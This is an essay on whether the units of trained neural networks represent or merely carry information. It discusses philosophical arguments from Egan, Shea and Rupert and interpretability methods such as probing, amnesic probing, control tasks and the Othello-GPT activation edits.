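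Egan thinks that content could explain something only if scientists distinguished internal states partly by their content and a natural relation determined that content. She denies both. A system could compute the same mathematical function in surroundings where its states had different content. A researcher who says a brain area represents faces could instead have said it represents face-like shapes, or two dots above a curved line, since the area's activity covaries with all of them.

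In addition to the mathematics, however, Egan's explanations include the algorithm, the structures that carry it out, and what she calls the ecological component, meaning facts about what the internal states reliably covary with in normal conditions. These are facts about information in the sense of covariation, so Egan keeps the information that a unit carries even though she objects to saying that the unit represents horses rather than horse-like shapes. A critic who wants to drop the information too needs a stronger argument than hers.

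Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques, by Chang and Tsao, meets them. Chang and Tsao described each face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that a face cell's response is roughly a dot product, which means that the cell multiplies each of the 50 numbers $x_i$ by a weight $a_i$ of its own and adds the results:

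$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_i x_i$$

Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that the two groups compute the same function, so only their content distinguishes them.

This depends on counting every dot product as the same function. Units h1 and h2 also do the same kind of arithmetic, but we can tell them apart by their thresholds without mentioning content. Heemskerk anticipates this point and replies that no mathematical principle determines a face cell's weights, which reflect the features that the cell responds to. We can't tell from the weights alone which of them concern shape, but we can tell from the cell's covariation with shape, and Egan already includes covariation in her account. The study shows that a purely mathematical explanation of face recognition would be incomplete, which Egan can accept.

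Heemskerk also imagines that all faces become flat but emit distinctive sounds, and that the cells come to carry information about sound. Face recognition would either fail or work differently, so changing the content would change the system. But the receptors that feed the cells now respond to sound, so the causes have changed too. A cleaner test would keep the wiring fixed and change only the surroundings. If we move the exclusive-or network from door sensors to smoke detectors, h1 covaries with something new, but nothing inside the network changes.

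If content is a gloss, it could still be very useful. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, imagines someone who finds a computer on a beach. She might describe its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, because logic gives her a model of the machine's causal structure. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, when they used an irregularity in the moon's motion as a model for one of its devices. Richmond thinks talk of representation can help in this way without naming any special relation between the machine and the moon. By the same reasoning, thinking of h1 as "at least one" and h2 as "both" makes it obvious why subtracting h2 from h1 gives "exactly one". This is a good reason for researchers to talk about representations, but it makes such talk a way of finding causal facts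 rather than an addition to them.

### The same weights with more information

The wiring alone doesn't determine how much information h1 carries about an input, which weakens the redundancy objection. Suppose the inputs always agree, as they would if both sensors were on the same door, and are on half the time. Then h1 is on exactly when the first input is, so it carries a full bit about that input instead of 0.311 bits, although no weight has changed.

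More generally, let each input be on half the time, and let $q$ be the probability that they agree. Unit h1 is off only when both inputs are off, which happens with probability $q/2$, and then the first input is certainly off. When h1 is on, the first input is on with probability $1/(2-q)$. With $H$ again standing for the entropy of a yes-or-no condition, we get

$$I(X_1;h_1) = 1 - \left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right) H\!\left(\frac{1}{2-q}\right)$$

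| How often the inputs agree | Bits h1 carries about the first input | How often the output is on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | always |
| Half the time | 0.311 | half the time |
| 90% of the time | 0.758 | 10% of the time |
| Always | 1 | never |

Mutual information depends on both the wiring and the input distribution, so the narrow causal role doesn't determine it. For any given pair of inputs, forcing h1 on or off has the same effect on the output in every row. The weights alone therefore don't contain all the information.

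But the narrow description can leave out a fact that explains nothing. In the bottom row, h1 carries as much information about the first input as any unit could, but the output never comes on because h2 carries the same bit and always cancels h1.

The critic can also widen the causal description to include the statistics of the environment. Let $W$ be some condition in the world, such as an open door, let $X$ be the network's inputs, and let $U$ be a unit's activation. If the world affects the unit only through the inputs, then

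$$p(w,u) = \sum_x p(w,x)\,p(u\mid x)$$

The wiring determines $p(u\mid x)$ and the environment determines $p(w,x)$. Anyone who has both distributions can calculate how much information the unit carries about the condition, so the wiring and the environment together determine every fact about information.

This description has to cover more than the unit's own causes and effects. Suppose that opening the door also rings a bell in another room. Unit h1 then carries information about the bell, even though neither affects the other. The critic can include the bell by describing the door as a common cause, but the wide causal role then becomes a description of the network's whole surroundings, including how often events occur. It entails every correlation, and most of these are irrelevant to how well the network works. That leaves a defender to argue that picking out some of these correlations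 explains things that are hard to see in the full description.

Shea argues against critics who would replace content with a list of correlations and functions. He thinks such a list is too complicated to explain much and leaves out the fact that these properties tend to occur together, which lets us infer some from others. If the critics accept that the properties cluster and only refuse to call the cluster representation, he regards the remaining disagreement as a dispute about a label.

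### Explaining success

Shea agrees that attributing content to something sometimes adds no explanation. For example, saying that a rifle's firing pin represents the movement of the user's finger would only relabel one step in a causal chain.

He contrasts this with a monkey that has learned to choose whichever of two buckets contains more objects. Activity in part of its brain tracks the number of objects in each bucket, and many different patterns of light and sound can produce that activity. The monkey can also reach for a bucket with many different movements. If we traced each route from the senses to the muscles, we would treat every route as a separate case. We can explain them all at once by saying that the monkey's brain tracks number and the monkey picks the bucket with more objects. Shea calls this *bridging*, and compares it to watching a teenager play a game on a phone, where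 the thumb movements look random until we see what they do on the screen.

Bridging also lets us explain success and failure in the same terms. The monkey usually picks the fuller bucket because its brain represents the numbers correctly. If noise makes the activity for the emptier bucket too high, the monkey picks that bucket because its brain has misrepresented the number.

Shea borrows the idea of a *program explanation* from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A square peg won't go into a round hole of the same area. Particular bits of wood block it, but we can tell from its square shape that it would be blocked whichever bits touched. In the same way, we may be able to tell from content what would happen over a range of causal processes. Shea leaves open whether content is itself a cause.

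He doesn't claim this advantage for everything with content. A thermostat that used both sunlight and heat to keep a room's temperature steady might meet his conditions, but he thinks describing its mechanism would explain it about as well. For similar reasons, content would add little to an explanation of h1 when each input comes from one sensor and the output drives one lamp. It could add more for a classifier's unit that responds to horses in many positions and kinds of light.

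The critic can still ask what is informational about bridging. "Putting more objects in a bucket makes the monkey choose it" is a causal claim, and it covers all the routes at once. Shea has a good argument against explanations that are too detailed, but a causal explanation doesn't have to be detailed. Correlation does add something to the direct causes when a state's success depends on something that doesn't cause the state. The clearest example is the bacteria whose magnetosomes follow the magnetic field towards oxygen-free water, but Shea doesn't count this as representation because the bacteria don't produce the outcome robustly enough.

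### Behaviour directed at things

Ramsey objects that receptors respond reliably, but so do things throughout nature, so responding reliably can't be what makes something a representation. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, replies that the same reasoning would rule out most of science, and that a common ingredient can have a special role in the right kind of system. For example, electrostatic forces act everywhere and also help explain how cells copy DNA into RNA, but nobody concludes that molecular biology has no concepts of its own.

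Rupert proposes that a detector becomes a *mental* representation when it meets three conditions:

- **Architecture.** It belongs to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour.
- **Tracking.** It helps to produce behaviour directed at the same thing that it tracks.
- **Processing.** It has this role because of operations distinctive of cognition, such as backpropagation.

Rupert's example is a unit that covaries with John's presence. The unit contributes to the subject's behaviour both when she says "Hi, John" and when she gives him the thing he asked to borrow last week. Rupert points out that cognitive science describes much of its data by what behaviour is directed at, not by which muscles move. An explanation that covered only what happens inside the body could not account for data described in these terms.

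This is a good answer to the complaint that detectors are too common. The third condition also excludes the firing pin and might include the hidden units of a trained classifier. But under this condition, whether a unit counts as a mental representation depends on how it got its weights, so an engineer who set the same weights by hand would not have built one.

It is less clear that Rupert has answered the redundancy objection. He reports Ramsey's reply that the real worry is about the role of detectors, which seem to be causal mediators in brains as in thermostats. The architecture and processing conditions concern where the mediator is and how it got there. Only the tracking condition gives information a role, and a wide causal description can include tracking too. For example, John's arrival activates the unit, and the unit's activity leads the subject to greet John.

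### Picking one cause out of many

A horse reflects light, the light reaches a camera, the camera produces pixels, and the pixels activate a hidden unit. All of these are causes of the activation, so a wide causal description gives no obvious reason to say that the unit is about the horse. Defenders of information might hope to do better, but mutual information on its own favours the wrong end of the chain. If the horse affects the unit only through the pixels, then

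$$I(\text{horse};U) \le I(\text{pixels};U)$$

Processing can lose information about a source but can't create it, a result known as the *data-processing inequality*. So the unit can never carry more information about the horse than about the pixels.

Bridging helps with part of the problem. Suppose that eight kinds of photograph are equally common, four showing different views of a horse and four showing other animals, and that a unit turns on for all the horse photographs and no others. The unit carries one bit about whether the photograph shows a horse, but only 0.138 bits about whether it shows a particular view, such as the front, so "horse" is a much better candidate for what the unit represents than any single view. But the disjunction problem remains, because the unit carries just as much information about whether the photograph has one of the pixel patterns that turn it on.

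If we grant that the unit has the function of carrying information about horses, then what it represents is settled, but by the function rather than the information. Heemskerk suggests instead counting only the information that the rest of the system can decode, which brings the content closer to the senses. A toad catches more food when flies are around, but it may only be able to decode the presence of small black dots. We might prefer to cite the dots when explaining how the toad's brain works, but we need the flies to explain why the toad is well fed.

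Rupert has an argument that might exclude lists. If the subject says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, the claim that her unit represents John-or-Tom would fit everything she has done so far. Rupert compares this claim to *over-fitting*, where a statistical model follows the quirks of its data so closely that it predicts new data badly. The comparison seems right for a one-off mistake, but it doesn't help with a classifier's unit that responds to every cow at night, because "horse or cow at night" predicts the unit's future activations better than "horse" does.

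### Explaining networks with different wiring

Another network computes exclusive or with different hidden units, g1 and g2. Unit g1 comes on when only the first input is on, g2 comes on when only the second is on, and the output comes on if either of them does. The two networks give the same outputs, but their hidden units have different narrow causal roles. Forcing h1 on changes the output only when both inputs are off, whereas forcing g1 on also changes it when both inputs are on.

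We can explain both networks' success by saying that the hidden layer carries a full bit about whether exactly one input is on, in a form that the output unit can read from a weighted sum. This explanation ignores differences that don't matter. The critic can match it with a causal claim that is equally general, namely that the hidden layer turns the output on if and only if exactly one input is on. (Causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple causal model fits a complicated mechanism, makes such claims precise.)

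Information adds more to a causal explanation when we ask what a network could *not* do. If h2 breaks, only h1 reaches the rest of the network, and h1 carries 0.311 bits about whether exactly one input is on. The later layers can do no better than output "no" when h1 is off and "yes" when it is on, which is right three times out of four. Adding more layers or retraining them would not help, because the data-processing inequality implies that no later stage can carry more than 0.311 bits about the condition. This limit explains the failure for every possible wiring of the later layers, while tracing the causes through one wiring explains only that network's failure.

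In this small example, the critic could point out that h1 is in the same state whether one input is on or both are, so nothing that depends on h1 alone can distinguish the two cases. In a large network with noisy or partial correlations, a unit may only be *more likely* to be active in one case than in the other. The probabilities then limit how well anything that depends on that unit alone can distinguish the cases, and it would make little sense to state this limit without them. This seems to be a real advantage of describing units by the information they carry. However, the limit doesn't depend on whether carrying information is a unit's function, and it would also hold if the weights were random.

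### New photographs and broken correlations

A network could label its training photographs by storing them in a table, but this wouldn't work for new photographs. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) shows why with a grey picture of Poldrack's cat. The picture has 1,542,984 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are $256^{1{,}542{,}984}$ possible pictures of that size. The image classifiers the paper discusses had only tens of millions of adjustable parameters, but they could still recognise cats in photographs that weren't in their training data.

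Poldrack thinks this is possible because the networks' structure suits the structure of the world. Nearby pixels usually belong together, and a cat that moves slightly to the left is still a cat. A network that uses these regularities can treat huge numbers of images alike. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain internal states that correspond systematically to the world, and that these states meet Ramsey's job description. His argument relies on more than reliable responses, since cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar and few philosophers would call them representations of it.

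Poldrack's argument explains something that a list of weights leaves out. The weights determine the network's answer to each new photograph, but to explain why the answers tend to be right, we also need to know how the network's way of grouping photographs relates to what is in them. A wide causal description would have to mention the same relation, so his case is stronger against narrow explanations than against wide ones.

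Generalising to new photographs also doesn't show that a network represents the objects in them. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, describes how a classifier might appear to recognise eagles by the beak and white head but really rely on the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. It would also do well on new wildlife photographs, since blurred backgrounds are common in those too.

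Suppose that half the photographs in each set show eagles, and that a classifier answers "eagle" whenever a hidden unit detects a blurred background.

| Set of photographs | Eagle photographs with blur | Other photographs with blur | Correct answers | Bits the unit carries about eagles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife magazine | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.714 |
| Phone snapshots | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
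| Nest cameras and pet portraits | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.714 |

The classifier's narrow causal role is the same in all three rows. Someone who knows only the weights can predict its answer to any particular photograph but not how often it will be right. Knowing that its success depends on the correlation between blur and eagles lets us predict that it will fail on phone snapshots without testing it on any. The correlation may result from how people photograph distant animals, so the prediction doesn't require the eagle to cause the blur. Shea makes the general point that content helps predict what a system will achieve as long as the relevant parts of its environment stay the same.

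In the bottom row, the unit carries as much information about eagles as it did in the wildlife magazine, but the classifier is nearly always wrong because the correlation has reversed. So the number of bits doesn't explain success here. We need to know which way the correlation runs and how the network uses it. The critic can also derive every figure in the table from the wiring and the frequencies of blur, but can't make the prediction without mentioning the correlation, whatever they call it.

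This kind of prediction is only as reliable as the evidence about what the network relies on. A common source of evidence is a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. Duede warns that these maps can be interpreted in too many ways. Highlighting around an eagle's head doesn't establish that the network uses the concept of a head, and the absence of activity in some units might matter as much as its presence in others.

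### Can one stored item explain one behaviour?

Explanations that cite information usually cite one piece of it, as when we say that a classifier labelled a picture "cow" because it had learned that cows stand in fields. But a network doesn't store what it has learned as separate pieces. If every weight contributes to every output, it isn't obvious how one piece of information could explain one behaviour rather than all of them.

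The difficulty comes from *superpositional* storage, in which the same weights store several items at once, and not simply from spreading an item over many weights. A book is spread over many pages, and we can still say that someone acted on what was in it. Even with superpositional storage, it may be possible to separate what each item contributes.

A single output unit with two inputs can illustrate this. Suppose that it has learned to answer 3 to the input pattern (1, 1) and 1 to the pattern (1, −1). Weights of 2 and 1 give both answers, and each weight is needed for both. But we can split the weights into two parts:

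$$(2,\,1) = (1.5,\,1.5) + (0.5,\,-0.5)$$

Subtracting the part (1.5, 1.5) changes both weights, but the answer to the first pattern drops from 3 to 0 while the answer to the second is still 1. Saying that the unit answers 3 because of the first thing it learned is therefore informative, since removing the second thing would not change that answer.

The separation is clean because the dot product of the two patterns is zero. If the second pattern were (1, 0) instead, with the same answers as before, the weights would have to be 1 and 2. Removing the first item could mean setting its answer to 0 and leaving the other answer alone, in which case the item contributed 3. It could also mean using the weights that training on the second item alone would have produced, starting from zero. Those weights are 1 and 0, so the unit would answer 1 to the first pattern, and the first item contributed 2.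 Explanations by single items still make sense here, but they depend on what we count as the network without the item. In a large nonlinear network, there may be many ways to define that.

Duede has a more general doubt. He grants that the internal states of networks are representations in the functional sense common in AI research and neuroscience. But he thinks we have no good reason to believe that a network trained on some part of the world is a detailed model of it, in which we could say what most of the units and weights stand for. He thinks trained networks are more like highly idealised models, in which many of the parts correspond to nothing in particular.

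Duede holds the same view when information is distributed across many units. A defender might say that each unit stands for a set of things, and that a pattern of active units picks out whatever belongs to all the sets. Duede replies that this assumes the units have contents, which is what the defender needs to show. A defender might instead say that every unit helps to represent everything. But then each unit's contribution would change if we trained the network slightly longer or added one training example, and Duede doubts that anything so unstable could have a definite meaning.

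Instability is a weaker objection than it looks, because a unit could have a content in one trained network and a different one, or none, in the next. A computer program may keep a customer's address in a different part of memory each time it runs, but on any given run, that part of memory still holds the address. And changing every weight need not change every behaviour, as in the example of the output unit with two inputs. Duede has a stronger case when researchers treat a network's insides as evidence about the world. One network learned to predict the energy involved in forming chemical compounds, and its first layer seemed to group elements as the periodic table does. The researchers took this to show that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. To find out whether its predictions depend on that grouping, they would have to change the grouping inside the running network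 and see which predictions changed.

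## Do trained networks use the information their units carry?

Researchers can test whether a network depends on a piece of information by altering the activations that carry it and seeing whether the output changes. They first have to find the information, usually with a probe.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the language of its input. She runs English and French sentences through the model, records the layer's activations for each sentence, and labels each record with the sentence's language. Then, without changing the model's weights, she trains a probe on most of the records to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts these remaining labels accurately, the activations covary with the language.

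Whether a probe's accuracy is good depends on how easy the property is to guess. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, labelled 93.5% of words correctly, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

A probe's errors also give an estimate of mutual information. Let $T$ be the property and $R$ the activations. If $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average surprise, in bits, at the correct label, then

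$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) estimated that English parts of speech have an entropy of 3.61 bits and that a probe on BERT leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech. They may carry more, because a better probe might make fewer errors. For the same reason, a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

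A successful probe may have found something other than what the researcher was looking for. Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones from the activations of a 30-billion-parameter language model. The probes were accurate on statements like those in their training data, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements. Those probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually went along with truth. An auditor who relied on such a probe to catch a model lying could get the wrong answer just because of how a sentence was worded.

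### The sentence already contains the information

Even a perfect probe would leave open what the network has achieved. The data-processing inequality implies that activations computed from a sentence $S$ can't carry more information about a property than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add a mild assumption, that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences. In that case someone could in principle work out the sentence from the activations, so the activations can't carry less information either:

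$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

This would be true of any network that keeps different sentences distinct, including one with random weights. So if "the network has learned about grammar" meant only that its activations carry information about grammar, we could say so before training. (The equality applies to BERT's activations as a whole. A single unit can carry much less than the input does, as h1 does in the exclusive-or network.)

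Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much a probe gains from BERT compared with fastText, a system that gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages they tested, and its largest advantage was 8.8% of the total uncertainty, in Korean. For the grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in every language, but by 12.2% at most.

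In some languages, the estimate for BERT was lower than the estimate for fastText because the probes had too little training data to extract all the information in BERT's activations. The true value for BERT can't be lower, since fastText's vectors depend only on the word, and the word can be recovered from BERT's activations.

A similar worry predates language models of this kind. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s were impressed that the hidden layers of networks like NETtalk grouped their inputs into linguistically meaningful categories. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) discusses work by Finch and Chater, who found very similar categories without a network, by counting which words occurred near each other in online discussion group messages. Thornton concludes that the groupings mainly reflect the statistics of the training text. This is a fair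 warning against reading too much into a diagram of clusters, but a network may still need a lot of computation to turn statistics in the text into something its later layers can use.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes this work into account. They point out that an encrypted message carries as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the message is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it.

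Their measure starts with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders, such as all linear probes. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)$ be the lowest average surprise that any decoder in the family can achieve when it sees the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ the lowest it can achieve without them. The *usable information* is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)$$

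If the family contains every possible decoder, usable information is the same as mutual information. For a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation, such as decrypting the message, can create usable information.

The exclusive-or network does too. Its two inputs together determine whether exactly one of them is on, but a decoder that turns a weighted sum of them into a probability can't use this. Any weight it gives to the first input helps in one case and hurts equally in another, so the best it can do is answer "50%" every time. The same kind of decoder can get the answer right from h1 and h2, with as much confidence as we like.

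| Source | Shannon bits about "exactly one input is on" | Bits a linear decoder can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two inputs | 1 | 0 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden layer adds no Shannon information, but it raises the usable information from zero to one bit. Usable information seems to describe what the layer does for the network much better than Shannon information does. It is also more informative than tracing the causes through one particular output unit, because it covers every set of weights that unit could have had.

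A critic will point out that we chose linear decoders because the next part of the network computes a weighted sum. If that part could compute exclusive or by itself, the information in the inputs would already have been usable, and the hidden layer would not have made it more usable. So we can use the measure to learn about a network only once we know some causal facts about what comes next.

Other measures account for the amount of data available to train the decoder. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how long a message Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both have the activations but only she has the labels. The length reflects both the decoder's final accuracy and the effort of extracting the property. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the argument from the data-processing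 inequality along similar lines. They measure how much information a learner with limited data could extract, which processing can increase or decrease. With very few examples, the learner got less information from BERT's activations than from a much simpler description of the words, because it overfitted.

These measures are useful to someone who wants to train a new classifier on top of BERT. They are less relevant to what BERT itself does, because its later layers are already trained and don't need to learn from examples. No measure of usable information shows that a network uses the information. For example, a linear decoder can extract a full bit about the first input from h3, even though h3 is idle.

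### How much of the work does the probe do?

With enough training data, a powerful probe could learn almost any task from activations that keep sentences distinct. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they made a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as a comma. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

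They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*. They ran their tests on ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads a sentence in both directions, and on a version of it whose context layers had random weights.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
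| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The more powerful probe is only 0.1 points better at the real task, but it memorises random tags almost perfectly, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high score. The untrained layers do nearly as well as the trained ones on the real tags, as we would expect from the data-processing inequality argument. Hewitt and Liang think probes on the first layer may do slightly better than those on the second because the word's identity is easier to read there.

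Pimentel and colleagues object that there is nothing wrong with memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising a lot of words. They think a researcher who wants to know how much information the activations carry should use the most accurate probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. One of its probes got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, but other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. That doubt seems right, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations make the words easy to tell apart.

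This disagreement largely goes away if we use the most accurate probe to estimate how much information there is, and a selective one to get a better idea of whether that information is in a simple form. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. But a highly selective probe could still be reading information that the network does not use.

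### Removing information from BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether the model could still predict words. They call this *amnesic probing*. First they trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Then they removed the directions that affected the classifier's predictions, by projecting the activations onto the remaining directions. They repeated this with new classifiers until none could beat always guessing the most common label by more than a percentage point.

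In the exclusive-or network, removing the direction "h1 minus h2" replaces both activations with their average, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how many inputs are on. The output unit then always receives zero and never comes on. The activations still carry all the Shannon information, since an average of 0.5 means that exactly one input is on. But they have lost the information that a weighted sum can use, which was the only kind the output unit could respond to. If we remove "h1 plus h2" instead, the output stays the same.

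Removing any direction from BERT may do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They did both at the final layer, just before BERT predicts a word. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
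| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

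Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but removing this information didn't make BERT worse at predicting words. They conclude that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the information. They also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for predicting words. However, they tested just six properties, so they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

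The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for broad parts of speech, where removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points and removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. The evidence is poor for grammatical relations, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random lowered accuracy nearly as much.

BERT could see the words in these tests. Elazar and colleagues also ran the tests with the words hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Removing information about grammatical relations then left accuracy at 4.67%, the same as removing random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, a little more than random removal did. So even the clearest example of unused information may be used a little, and the model may also have used it in an earlier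 layer.

### The class a unit matters for

Researchers often describe a unit in an image classifier by its most selective class, roughly the class it responds to most. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) tested whether this shows what the unit is for. He measured how selective units were, then lesioned (disabled) them to see which classes the network got worse at recognizing. A unit's selectivity for a class was weakly associated with its importance for that class, but the class it was most important for was rarely the one it was most selective for.

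A made-up example shows how this could happen. A classifier scores each possible animal and picks the one with the highest score. One unit has an activation of 10 for a horse and 4 for a dog, and it adds this activation to the "horse" and "dog" scores only. For a photograph of a horse, "horse" scores 30 and its nearest rival, "cow", scores 12. If we lesion the unit, "horse" drops to 20 and still wins. For a photograph of a dog, "dog" scores 14 and "wolf" scores 12, so lesioning the unit drops "dog" to 10 and the classifier answers "wolf". The unit responds most to horses, but lesioning it makes the classifier misidentify dogs.

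Martin's result is a problem for anyone who infers a unit's function from what it carries most information about. But it doesn't show that the unit's function is to recognise dogs, because a lesion shows what goes wrong without the unit, and that depends on how much the other units compensate.

The association also depends on how Martin measured selectivity. He found that common measures often gave nearly all units very high or very low scores, which may hide differences between units and so weaken the association.

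### Othello-GPT

Removing information or lesioning a unit shows only that performance gets worse. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes these methods from changing what the activations encode, which allows a more specific test. If a network uses a state as information about something, giving the state a false value should produce the mistake that fits that value.

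The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, and one move can change many of those colours.

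*Representation in large language models* describes how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of Othello games written as lists of moves. The model never saw a board and was not given the rules, but at its best, 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal.

One explanation is that the model had memorised which moves follow which. To test this, Li and colleagues retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, which removed many possible positions from its training data. It still predicted legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. This makes simple memorisation very unlikely, but good predictions alone don't show that the model keeps track of the board.

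Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes failed and nonlinear ones succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that linear probes also succeed if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

The exclusive-or network helps explain why the labels matter so much. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. Working out the colour from these two facts is an exclusive-or problem, which a weighted sum can't solve. The first experimenters' linear decoder therefore failed because they had labelled the discs by colour, even though the activations contained the information.

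Nanda and colleagues edited the model's activations using the directions their probe had found. At each layer, they added a vector that changed a square from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, and left the list of moves unchanged. The model's predictions then changed to fit the edited board.

The edits are better evidence of use than anything a probe can provide. The probe found the directions purely by their covariation with the board, so it could have picked out directions the model doesn't use. But the edits had the effects we would expect from the rules of Othello if the model used those directions to track who owned each square.

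Nanda and colleagues also found that, later in a game, Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it has finished computing the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move late in the game, so the model can do well without using information about which player owns each square. Any board information it computes after the move can't have affected that move. The model may therefore use this kind of information early in a game but not near the end.

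The experiment also leaves open whether the directions represent a board or only patterns in the list of moves. The list determines the board, so it contains all the information about who owns each square. The network puts this information into a form that its later layers can use. In any game played by the rules, "this square is mine" and "the moves so far are of the kind that make this square mine" are either both true or both false, and an edit that makes the model act as if one were true also makes it act as if the other were true.

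### Newer experiments on language models

Othello-GPT is tiny and plays one game, but the same problems arise in larger models, where a state may carry information about many things at once. In 2024 Anthropic found a direction in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed its activation far above its normal range, the model brought up the bridge unprompted and even claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the direction can affect the output. It is weaker evidence about what the direction does in ordinary conversations, where its activation is much lower.

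*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) connects probes and interventions more closely, using two relatively small open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The experimenters *patched* hidden states from the models' step-by-step reasoning, copying each into another run. Only some of these states let the model recover the answer. The experimenters then trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether patching it would work.

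A probe could do well here by detecting a state's position in the reasoning, since earlier states worked more often than later ones. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

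So the activations contain decodable information about their own causal effects, beyond what position explains. Probes may therefore help researchers find states worth changing. But a probe can predict that patching a state will work without having found the part of the state that makes it work. To show that the probe has found that part, experimenters would have to change what the probe reads and leave the rest of the state alone.

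A negative result is also hard to interpret. In the exclusive-or network with a duplicate of h1, disabling one copy doesn't change the output, even though that copy was one of the causes. Yetman compares this to a grease fire and a lightning strike setting a house alight at the same time. Either would have burned it down, so preventing only one wouldn't have saved it. He suggests running the model again and disabling each candidate in turn. With two copies of h1, we would also have to disable both at once to see that the network needs at least one.

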